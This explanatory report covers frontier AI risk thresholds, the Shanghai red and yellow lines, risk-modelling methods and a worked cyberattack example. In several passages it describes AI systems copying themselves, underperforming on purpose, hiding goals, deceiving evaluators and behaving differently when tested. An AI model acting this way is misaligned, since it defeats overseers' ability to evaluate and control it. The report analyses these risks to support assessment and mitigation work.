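The Shanghai framework combines an intolerable outcome with an earlier warning. A red line marks the outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to it. To draw the lines, assessors consider where people would deploy a model, who or what would pose the threat, and which capability would make the harm possible. The result places a model in one of three zones:

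| Zone | What it means | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is manageable | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed a yellow line but no red line | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | The model has crossed a red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards reduce the risk enough |

These zones resemble the ones in ALARP, but ALARP sorts risks by probability and includes a test for when the operator can stop adding safeguards. The yellow zone, as Chen and colleagues describe it, calls for stronger safeguards without a comparable cost-benefit test.

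Chen and colleagues assessed models against the lines in July 2025. For three of the main dangers, they looked for the following:

- **Cyber offence:** the model can move from analysing a weakness in software to writing a working exploit on its own. In a simpler test, it must get into a server and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag.
- **Biological risk:** the model can find errors in laboratory procedures, which could help an attacker attempt a complex weapon. Other questions test whether it has hazardous knowledge, can reason with it, and refuses to share it.
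- **Loss of control:** the model can copy its weights, code and software environment onto other machines and run there without supervision. The team also looked for deliberate underperformance in tests and for hidden goals during AI research.

These tests measure abilities and behaviour, while the thresholds concern scenarios and outcomes, so someone has to decide how well a model must do on the tests before a scenario becomes credible. A model might correct every mistake in a laboratory procedure and still be of little use to someone who can't get the ingredients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap for biological and chemical risks, saying that stronger conclusions would need detailed threat modelling.

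The refusal tests are also hard to interpret, because a model that knows how to make a toxin but refuses to explain it has both the dangerous capability and a safeguard against its misuse. If the developer places the model in a lower zone because it refuses, the developer should be sure that attackers can't get round the refusal or, in an open-weight model, remove it.

Chen and colleagues didn't assign a zone to collusion, in which several AI agents work together to commit fraud. They consider it a systemic risk that can't be judged from one model's capability.

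### The five red lines from Beijing

The idea of red lines for AI was already familiar to scientists in China and elsewhere. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement that set out five of them. Under the statement, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
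- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines.

Two months later, at the Seoul summit, the chief executive of Concordia AI said there was an "urgent need" for international agreement on red lines, which he described as risks the international community may find intolerable. Concordia then wrote the 2025 framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose evaluations include counterparts to most of the Beijing red lines. Chen and colleagues tested for self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, biological and chemical risks, cyber offence and deception. They also added tests for persuasion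 and collusion, but had no separate test for power seeking.

The framework's main change is to give developers something to do before a model crosses a red line. The Beijing statement names what should never happen but has no equivalent of the yellow zone. Its red line on power seeking is also hard to test because it concerns what a system does, and a model may behave well in every test but still seek power in a situation no evaluator thought to create. The red line on deception helps protect the others because a model that can mislead its evaluators may make every other test result unreliable.

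Campaigners have continued to press governments for similar limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the organisation helped present at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025.

### Comparing the developers' thresholds

The main American developers use different names for their thresholds and group dangers differently. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below are based on the framework versions that METR compared in December 2025.

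| Developer | Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Significant help in making novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
| Anthropic | AI R&D | A dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as two years of progress in one |
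| OpenAI | High | Meaningful help for a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat; removing the main obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks; research help equal to a good mid-career engineer for every OpenAI researcher |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat; finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help; fully automated AI research |
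| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Enough help with weapons or cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale; major acceleration or automation of AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds | A test result suggesting that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next evaluation |
| Meta | High | Deployment could substantially contribute to any scenario for a catastrophic outcome |
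| Meta | Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to such a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |

Anthropic and OpenAI both set a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher threshold for help with new weapons. The two kinds of help depend partly on different skills. A model could suggest a new molecule to an expert but be of little use to a novice who can't keep a cell culture alive. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model below the lower threshold is also below the higher one.

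Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, which normally means probability multiplied by severity. Its Critical Capability Levels for misuse are therefore the closest in the table to risk thresholds, although they set no numerical limit. Its alert thresholds, like yellow lines, provide a warning before a model reaches the level of greatest concern. But a yellow line also requires controlled deployment, whereas an alert threshold mainly compensates for the time between tests.

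Meta describes its outcomes in more detail than its thresholds. Its criteria for including an outcome closely resemble the four features the Frontier Model Forum looks for in a risk. It lists separate biological and chemical outcomes for actors of different skill levels. Its cyberattack outcomes include a cheap, large-scale attack on a normally protected organisation and the automatic discovery and use of serious flaws in popular software.

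For loss of control, Meta focuses on two earlier failures that many possible disasters depend on, rather than trying to list every disaster a runaway system could cause. The two failures are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. A model could contribute to the first by recognising tests and changing its behaviour during them, or by speeding up research until new abilities appeared faster than staff could evaluate them. Focusing on these failures gives evaluators something they can test now, but it could miss a path to disaster that leaves both evaluation and monitoring intact.

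### Words that assessors can read differently

Most of these thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial", so two competent assessors can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

In a hypothetical trial, 5% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI, 12% complete it with models already on the market, and 14% complete it with a new model. An assessor who compares the new model with no AI will find an increase of nine percentage points and could reasonably call the help significant. Another who compares it with existing models will find an increase of two points and could reasonably call the help minor.

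Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists without it. Koessler and colleagues warn about measuring it against competitors' models. If every company compares its new model with what its rivals have released or are about to release, each may add a little risk without crossing a threshold, while the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's choice of the tools available in 2021, avoids this. For many of its scenarios, Meta compares a model with what would be possible without frontier AI.

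The choice of baseline doesn't settle how large an increase has to be. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" is stricter than "substantially contribute", but a company could argue that its model doesn't uniquely enable anything if a rival's model can already provide the same help.

Meta reduces the ambiguity for cyberattacks by giving evaluators more concrete tests. For one outcome, a model counts as High if, in up to ten attempts, it completes at least one realistic end-to-end attack on a corporate-scale network without triggering an alert from standard defences. For another, it must produce a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Each test produces a result that people can examine, though they can still disagree about whether the practice network was realistic.

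### Models that cross only with extra tools

A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when someone connects it to other software. For example, it may know too little biology to design a toxin on its own but be able to design one by operating specialised software. Meta lists the use of biological design tools among the capabilities that could help a skilled group make a more dangerous weapon.

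The sensible approach is to test what people will be able to build with a model. For products it runs itself, Meta tests the model with relevant tools and scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks. For models whose weights it releases, its evaluators also try fine-tuning, because anyone could do the same after release. The same model can therefore exceed the High threshold as an open-weight release but not as a closed product.

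Evaluators can test only with the tools they have. If someone produces much better scaffolding a year later, the model may cross a threshold even though its weights haven't changed. Meta requires a new safety report if a significant change to one of its released models, such as new tools, materially increases relevant capabilities. After smaller changes, the model keeps its old rating, even if they increase its capabilities. The rule depends on Meta recognising which changes are material, and a series of small improvements could add up to a large one. It also does little about tools that outsiders build for an open-weight model, since Meta can't take the weights back.

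### Treating uncertainty as a crossing

Sometimes tests show that a model may be dangerous but don't show whether it has crossed the threshold. The developer can then wait for better evidence or act as if it has.

For cyberattacks, evaluators at Meta start with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable computer. If the model's success rate in any category is at least 75% with ten attempts per challenge, Meta provisionally rates it High for the planned deployment and delays that deployment until more realistic tests are complete. This threshold is easy to reach, because a model that succeeds in only about 13% of independent attempts has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

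Meta made these early tests very sensitive because they are designed to show that danger is absent. They will produce false alarms, but a false alarm leads only to more testing and a delay, while missing a dangerous model could be far worse. If a model reaches the trigger, the developer then has to show that it is below the High threshold.

The Shanghai framework leaves more to judgement. In the first round of evaluations, Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. That is a weaker finding than confirming that they had, and a reader who saw only the colour yellow could easily confuse the two. A developer should apply the yellow-zone safeguards in either case, but also record which finding was made, because better tests might later justify removing the safeguards.

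If developers treat every doubtful test result as crossing a threshold, the threshold gradually becomes a measure of how good the tests are. Safeguards can also keep legitimate biologists or security researchers from using helpful tools, and a developer with weak tests would restrict them more often than one with good tests.

### Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, such as discovering a new way for a model to cause harm or learning that a capability is less dangerous than they feared. Meta allows itself to add or remove outcomes for reasons like these, although it expects outcomes to change less than the capabilities that lead to them. The second version of its framework added loss of control to a list that already included cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also widened the Critical threshold to include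 models that could contribute to a catastrophe during development, so at least some of its revisions have made the thresholds stricter.

Other changes are harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute assessed an Anthropic policy with thresholds called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newer names, CB-1 and CB-2, refer only to chemical and biological weapons, and the numbering restarts at 1. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework about two weeks before it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A company has the strongest reason to loosen a threshold when its next model is about to cross it, but the timing alone doesn't show that either company wanted weaker rules. OpenAI also had lessons to draw from the Hugging Face breach.

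A published risk threshold would help outsiders judge whether a company that loosens a capability threshold is correcting a mistake or accepting more risk. If the company had already said how much added risk it would accept, it could defend the change by showing that expected harm stayed within that limit. Without a stated limit, critics can compare the old and new wording but can't tell how much more risk the company has decided to take. A developer could also test its current model against both the old and new capability thresholds for a time and publish the results, which would show whether the model passed only because of the change.

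## How a risk is analysed

A limit on risk is useful only if the developer can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. Assessors therefore work out how a harm could happen, how likely each step is and how bad the result would be. Under the Shanghai framework, they develop a scenario, and sometimes a numerical estimate, using methods from ISO/IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques for any industry.

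### The six stages of the Shanghai framework

Concordia AI lists six stages in version 1.0 of the framework. Tse and colleagues follow the same six in their companion to version 2.0, which came out in July 2026:

1. **Identification:** assessors list the ways a general-purpose model could cause severe harm.
2. **Thresholds:** they set red and yellow lines. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and loss of control.
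3. **Analysis:** they estimate how close a model is to those lines.
4. **Evaluation:** they place the model in the green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Mitigation:** the developer adds safeguards, and assessors repeat the evaluation until the risk is acceptable.
6. **Governance:** risk committees and review boards check that everyone has done their part.

Assessors analyse a model's risks at three points in its life. The first is before development, when there is no model to test, so they have to forecast the risks from the planned model's size, its training data and the behaviour of earlier models. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models also forecast the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, so a developer planning a much bigger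 model should expect to depend more on its safeguards.

Before deployment, assessors can test the real model. After deployment, they watch how people use it and apply what they learn to the next model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, post-training methods, architecture, available tools or form of release. Otherwise, a developer could keep relying on a safety assessment made before the model gained web access and memory.

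Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies a risk, assesses the "inherent" risk, applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk and then decides whether to accept it. Inherent risk normally means the risk before any safeguards. Estimating it separately shows how much of a model's safety depends on safeguards that might fail.

### Environment, threat source and capability

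The Shanghai framework's method of analysis, E-T-C, is named after its three parts. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model, including the industry, the users, the regulations, the systems that depend on the model and the oversight available. The threat source (T) is whatever would set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a tendency of the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is the ability that would make the harm possible if the model had no additional safeguards.

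In the table below, the threat sources come from AI45Lab, and the environments and capabilities are examples.

| Type of risk | Deployment environment | Threat source | Enabling capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A public service with weak identity checks, and many poorly defended targets | Malicious outsiders | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Accident | A power grid where one failure can spread and staff have little time to step in | Human operating error or the model's misjudgement | Running equipment well enough that staff come to rely on it |
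| Loss of control | A computing cluster where AI agents have broad permissions and little supervision | The model's tendency to undermine human control | Copying itself, deceiving evaluators or doing AI research unaided |

For misuse, assessors need to know who might attack and what they can't yet do. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of attackers. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

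If a model's weights are public, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for amateurs to download. An assessor who asks only whether an amateur could remove the safeguards will therefore underestimate what amateurs can eventually do.

The capability that matters most is the one attackers lack, which Tse and colleagues call a bottleneck capability. For example, in the cyber tests in AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, models did much worse when they had to pick out vulnerable machines among harmless ones. If finding the right target is the bottleneck, better exploit writing may add little risk, while a small improvement in reconnaissance could add a lot. AI45Lab also separates "uplift", where a model helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", where an AI agent carries out the attack. The number of skilled criminals limits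 the harm from uplift much more than the harm from autonomous attacks.

E-T-C fits accidents less well. Many accidents happen when a model's ability falls short, whereas the term "enabling capability" suggests that danger grows with ability. More capable models can still cause accidents, however. Suppose one model handles half of all faults on a power grid correctly and another handles 999 out of 1,000. Operators will check everything the weaker model does, but they may stop checking the stronger one and miss the one fault it gets wrong. Assessors therefore have to consider how reliable a model is and how much staff trust it, as well as the hardest task it can do.

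For loss of control, the model is the threat source and also has the capability. AI45Lab distinguishes passive loss of control, in which human oversight gradually shrinks, from active loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine it. The Shanghai framework concentrates on the active kind. A model's tendency and ability are still worth separating because evaluators test them differently. They test whether a model can copy itself by telling it to try, but to test whether it tends to, they have to give it an opportunity without asking. A model that recognises this test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

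Tse and colleagues recommend judging the three E-T-C dimensions together, without a separate threshold for each. This makes sense, since a highly capable model may pose little risk in a well-supervised setting. But E-T-C has no formula for combining the dimensions, so two assessors could agree on all three and still disagree about the overall risk.

### What open weights change in the analysis

For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience (R), which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include DNA suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, strong cyber defences and public education about misinformation. The other three dimensions, environment, threat source and capability, determine how much danger a release creates. A model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what the society can absorb,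 which depends on its resilience.

Resilience matters for any model, because the same attack does less damage to a hospital with good backups. Open weights can also increase resilience, since defenders can run and adapt the model on their own machines. People can download the weights in every country at once, so a release has many receiving societies, though Tse and colleagues write of "the receiving society" as if there were only one. A disease or computer worm that starts in a poorly protected country can spread to a well-protected one. A developer who publishes weights worldwide should therefore probably judge the release by the least resilient places it will reach.

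The capability that assessors measure also depends on whether the model's weights are open. With a closed model, they can examine the product as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring. With an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want them to estimate the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. Asking the model ordinary questions gives only a lower bound, because someone might get better results by altering it. Evaluators therefore alter the model, for example by fine-tuning it for cyberattacks, and compare the result with what other open and closed models can do.

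This extended analysis covers only misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes either worse, and they plan to add them if such evidence appears. This is a reasonable way to decide what to study first, but a weaker basis for deciding whether to release a model, because a developer can't withdraw the weights if the evidence appears later.

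### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors should treat building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and severity as one task. Developers need the estimates to judge how worried to be about a scenario, and the estimates are hard to check without the scenarios behind them. The Shanghai framework leaves developers to choose a suitable method for each risk, and gives event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks as examples. All three can be applied to an invented case in which criminals try to shut down a hospital group's computers.

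An **event tree** starts with a first event and follows what could happen next. Here the first event is an attempted attack. Suppose the criminals have a 10% chance of getting into the network. If they get in, they have a 25% chance of staying undetected, and if they stay undetected, a 20% chance of reaching the systems the hospitals can't work without. The chance of success is:

10% × 25% × 20% = 0.5%

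If an AI model doubles an attacker's chance of breaking in and leaves the other steps unchanged, the attack's chance of success doubles from 0.5% to 1%. To build a tree of the attack's steps, assessors need to know how often attacks begin and how likely each step is given the steps before it. They also need to check whether the model affects more than one step. For example, a more skilful break-in may also be harder to detect, which would make 1% an underestimate.

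A **fault tree** starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the failure is that a criminal gets useful help from a model with safeguards. For this to happen, a filter must miss the request and the model must fail to refuse it. If the filter misses 20% of such requests and the model answers half of those that get through, criminals get help with 10% of these requests.

The assessors need a complete list of causes, a probability for each, and an understanding of how the causes combine. They can easily get the last one wrong. If they tested the filter and the model separately, they might multiply the two failure rates even though the same trick defeats both, and so underestimate the risk. In the worst case, every request that got past the filter would also work on the model, and criminals would get help 20% of the time.

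A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of uncertain quantities that influence one another, with probabilities that assessors can update as evidence arrives. Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be strong, letting 10% of attackers through, or weak, letting 60% through. A tester tries to get past them and fails. That would happen 90% of the time with strong safeguards and 40% of the time with weak ones, so the chance that they are strong rises from 50% to 69%:

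0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69

After five failed attempts it is 98%. This holds only if the testers were as skilled as real attackers and each attempt was different, because five versions of the same failed trick provide little more evidence than one.

Bayesian networks need more input than the other two methods. Assessors must supply starting probabilities and say how each quantity depends on the others. A yes-or-no event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. For AI, most of them would come from expert judgement.

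Touzet and colleagues also review methods that rely less on probabilities. Failure mode and effects analysis lists how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe instructions and interactions, which makes it useful for analysing accidents in which every part works as designed.

### A worked example of a cyberattack

Assessors can use the success rate from the event tree and the leak rate from the fault tree to estimate how many attacks will succeed. Suppose that in a normal year criminals make 20 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, which gives 0.10 expected successes. A new model without safeguards would attract more criminals and help all of them, so they would make 30 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, or 0.30 expected successes.

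Now suppose the developer adds safeguards that deny help to 90% of attempts. There are still 30 attempts, but 27 have the old success rate and only three have the higher one:

27 × 0.5% + 3 × 1% = 0.135 + 0.03 = 0.165

| Situation | Attempts a year | Expected successes a year | Increase caused by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new model | 20 | 0.10 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
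| Model with safeguards | 30 | 0.165 | 0.065 |

The last result means about one successful attack every six years. To estimate the harm, assessors would multiply that result by the damage a typical attack does. They would also need to check whether the model made attacks more damaging as well as more likely.

Whether 0.165 expected successes is acceptable depends on how the developer defined its limit. The model fails if expected successes from all causes must stay below 0.15, but passes if the model may add up to 0.10, because it adds only 0.065. If a company announced that its model was "within our risk limit", readers would need to know which kind of limit it meant to judge whether that was true, and few would think to ask.

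Both kinds of limit have drawbacks. Under a limit on total risk, a harmless model could fail because criminals already succeed often enough without it to exceed the limit. A limit on marginal risk avoids that, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases over successive releases can add up to a large one. In this example, a second developer could treat 0.165 as the baseline, add another 0.065 and pass the same test, bringing the total to 0.23. If both developers had to measure from the original 0.10, the second release would fail because the combined increase would be 0.13.

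Most of the added risk comes from the ten extra attempts, which would add 0.05 expected successes even if the model assisted none of them. The assistance itself adds only 0.015. Perfect safeguards would still leave 0.15 expected successes, which is not below the total limit. To reduce the risk further, the developer would have to discourage people from trying, perhaps by checking customers' identities.

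That conclusion depends on the assumption that criminals who can't get help carry on anyway. If the newcomers gave up when the model refused, 18 attempts without help and three with help would remain, for a total of 0.12. The model would then pass both tests, even though its abilities and safeguards were the same.

### How the result moves with the least certain input

Evaluators can measure success rates on practice networks and hire testers to attack the safeguards. They can't test how many criminals will try, so the number of attempts is probably the least certain input. The next table changes only that number, so 90% of attempts still get no help.

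| Attempts with the protected model | Expected successes | Increase | Total below 0.15? | Increase no more than 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | 0.138 | 0.038 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 0.165 | 0.065 | No | Yes |
| 40 | 0.220 | 0.120 | No | No |

The model fails the test of total risk at 28 attempts and the test of marginal risk at 37. If experts think anything from 20 to 40 attempts is plausible, the developer can't tell from the calculation whether the model is acceptable under either limit. But the calculation does show that the developer should spend its next month studying criminals rather than measuring the success rate more precisely.

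Other inputs can also change the result. If success rates were twice as high both with and without help, the protected model would add 0.13 and fail the marginal test at 30 attempts. If the developer published the weights and criminals removed the safeguards, the unprotected figure would apply, and the model would fail both tests. An autonomous agent could change the result even more, because one that succeeded only once in a thousand attempts but made 200 attempts a year would add 0.20 expected successes on its own.

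### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

A developer can't redo the whole calculation each time a test result comes in. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical method. The developer first states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. It then chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger, and key control indicators, which are measurable signs that the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches a certain level, the matching control indicator must be high enough to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance.

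In the hospital example, the tolerance could be an increase of 0.10 expected successes. The risk indicator could be attackers' success rate when the model helps them, and the control indicator could be the share of attempts to which the safeguards deny help. With 30 attempts a year, the pairs would be:

| Success rate with the model's help | Share of attempts that must get no help |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 67% |
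| 2% | About 89% |
| 5% | About 96% |
| 10% | About 98% |

This gives a precise meaning to the idea that safeguards should match capability. It also shows that the relationship is not linear. When the success rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the required denial rate rises by only about two percentage points. To achieve that small rise, the developer must roughly halve the share of attempts that get through, which is difficult because the last few gaps are usually the hardest to close.

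The pairs also improve on an ordinary conditional commitment because the developer promises a measured level of protection. A company that promises to deny help to 89% of attempts has to produce the test results, while a promise of "strong filters" could mean filters that stop half of all attacks.

But the indicators are only substitutes for what happens in the world. Attackers may be more patient than the testers, and staff who know that release depends on the denial rate may favour tests that produce a high rate. The table also depends on the guess of 30 attempts. If the true number were 40, the criminals would use up the whole tolerance without any help from the model, so the safeguards would have to deny help every time, and if it were higher, even that wouldn't keep the risk within the tolerance.

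### How the published frameworks measure up

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* builds on the scheme of Campos and colleagues to score companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance.

To do well on risk identification, a company must classify known risks, have a way to discover unknown ones, and explain how each could lead to harm. For analysis and evaluation, it should state the maximum risk it will accept, choose measurable indicators of danger and of how well its safeguards work, and leave a safety margin in case a dangerous capability appears unexpectedly. For treatment, it should specify its safeguards in advance and keep checking that they work. For governance, it should make clear who decides and who verifies the decision.

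The demand for a stated maximum is hard for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to meet, because their thresholds set no numerical limit on risk. An outsider who repeated the hospital calculation for one of their models would have no limit to compare the result with.

Scoring 65 criteria is more informative than METR's tally of which elements a policy contains, because a vague promise can earn less than a detailed one. But in a total score, good marks for governance can make up for a missing risk limit, and the weights depend on the assessors' views about what matters. A developer who thinks numerical limits are premature will lose marks for that view. The scores are also based on what companies have written, so a company with careful staff but a short document could score badly.

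The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the Code, companies list risks through a structured process that considers each risk's nature and sources, including the model's capabilities. Assessors using E-T-C do something similar, so a developer could probably use much of the same analysis for both.

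The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards to see how each could strengthen the other. A general standard such as ISO/IEC 31010 explains how to build a fault tree, but because it was written for every industry, it doesn't specify which AI abilities are dangerous. The frameworks name dangerous abilities and attach safeguards to them, but often leave out the reasoning that risk managers in other industries would have to record.

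Standards also draw attention to problems that AI specialists may overlook. Tse and colleagues point out that, under ISO/IEC 31010, assessors should consider human and organisational factors. In the hospital example, the safeguards might work in tests but then fail because two employees have to review 5,000 suspicious accounts a day, a problem that a benchmark of the model would not reveal.

Researchers at more than a dozen institutions, including the Oxford initiative, SaferAI and Concordia AI, wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). SaferAI and Concordia AI have each helped write a framework of their own. Their staff also contributed to this paper on what the field hasn't solved, which suggests that they see their frameworks as early versions.

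### The objection that the numbers are mostly guesses

Many developers would reply that they lack the data for numerical estimates, especially for capabilities and risks that, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, haven't emerged yet. An estimate of 0.165 expected attacks appears accurate to three decimal places even though its most important input may be a guess. Executives may give it more weight than an honest admission of uncertainty. A company that wants to release the model can also pass a test it would otherwise have failed by assuming 25 attempts instead of 30.

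The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, raises a more basic problem in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It accepts that experts can list worrying scenarios and early warning signs for each, but argues that such a list would be "incomplete in potentially fatal ways", because an unprecedented system may do things nobody could have expected. Better data wouldn't fix this, since an event tree can be accurate at every branch it includes and still omit the one that leads to disaster.

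People can use numbers to make a risk estimate look more precise than it is, but leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the guesses behind it. An assessor who says that a model gives criminals no "significant" help has still made assumptions about how many criminals there are and how often they succeed. Rating scales, such as the ones AI45Lab uses for severity and likelihood, have the same problem, since one person may use "unlikely" to mean 1% and another may use it to mean 20%. When the assumptions are written as numbers, an outside expert can say which of them is wrong.

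Developers can guard against false precision by publishing a range for every uncertain input and showing whether the decision changes within it. If a model passes with anywhere from 20 to 100 attempts, the exact number doesn't matter. If it passes at 25 but fails at 30, the developer doesn't know whether it passes, and should assume the higher figure until it learns more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites proposals for adverse event reporting, similar to the systems through which doctors report the side effects of medicines. Reports of failed or minor AI-assisted attacks would supply some of the missing figures.

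None of this answers MIRI's objection, because a range covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of. Open-ended testing and wide safety margins offer some protection against unforeseen scenarios, though nobody can say how much. Numerical estimates are therefore easiest to defend for misuse, particularly cybercrime, where assessors can count attackers, targets and past losses. They are hardest to defend for loss of control, where there are few incidents to learn from and the threat comes from a tendency that the model may not show during a test.

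## What evaluations under the red and yellow lines found

Many of the inputs to a risk estimate have to come from tests of real models. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first results under the red and yellow lines in July 2025, when Chen and colleagues reported on 18 models in seven areas of risk. No model had crossed a red line, but the results varied a lot between areas:

| Risk area | Result for the 18 models |
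|---|---|
| Cyber offence | None over the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None over the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow zone |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models |
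| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

Thirteen of the models had open weights and came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI. The other five were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini. The sample left out OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already on sale. The results therefore describe a selection of mid-2025 models that excludes the strongest ones.

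### Hacking tests in mid-2025

One of the two cyber tests used CyBench, a set of 40 problems from four professional-level hacking competitions. The problems test skills such as breaking codes, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. Each model controlled a computer with standard security tools and internet access, and used the result of each command to decide what to do next. It had one run at each problem, in which it could submit up to three answers and use up to 30 messages, or about 15 rounds of commands and results.

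DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 10 of the 40 problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini each solved nine, while two of the smallest models solved none. Most of the problems that any model solved had taken the fastest human team under 11 minutes, although two had taken 42 and 132 minutes. The models rarely recovered from a mistake. Of the 90 correct solutions across all the models and settings, 83 came on the first answer.

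Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before acting, made a large difference to some models:

| Model | Solved without extended reasoning | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8b | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen-3-32b | 5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b and QwQ-32b, a reasoning model built on Qwen-2.5 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with extended reasoning switched off, so its score may understate what it could do.

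Chen and colleagues calculated the "safety score" for this test as 1 minus the success rate, so DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.75. A model's safety score therefore falls whenever it gets better at hacking, even if its filters and refusals stay the same. The researchers plotted these scores against general capability and concluded that there is an "inherent trade-off" between capability and safety. The graph shows that models with greater general capability are better at hacking, but it can't show whether their developers' safeguards have kept up.

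The capability score on the other axis is relative to the other models in the study. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues used this formula:

Normalised score = (model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

They then averaged the results, giving half the weight to general tests and half to tests of cybersecurity knowledge. On one of the knowledge tests, the lowest score was 40.5 and the highest 78.5, so a model with 70.1 got a normalised score of 0.78. If a new model scored 95, the same model's normalised score would fall to 0.54. The scores can therefore be used to rank models within one study, but they don't measure how far capability has risen from one year to the next.

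### Biology, persuasion and self-replication

Other testers' findings suggest that Chen and colleagues were right to be cautious about biology. Concordia AI later launched a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covering models from 15 developers. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of that report, four models were better than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. One of them, o4-mini, was also in the Shanghai sample.

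The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, similarly reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, writing procedures and answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry.

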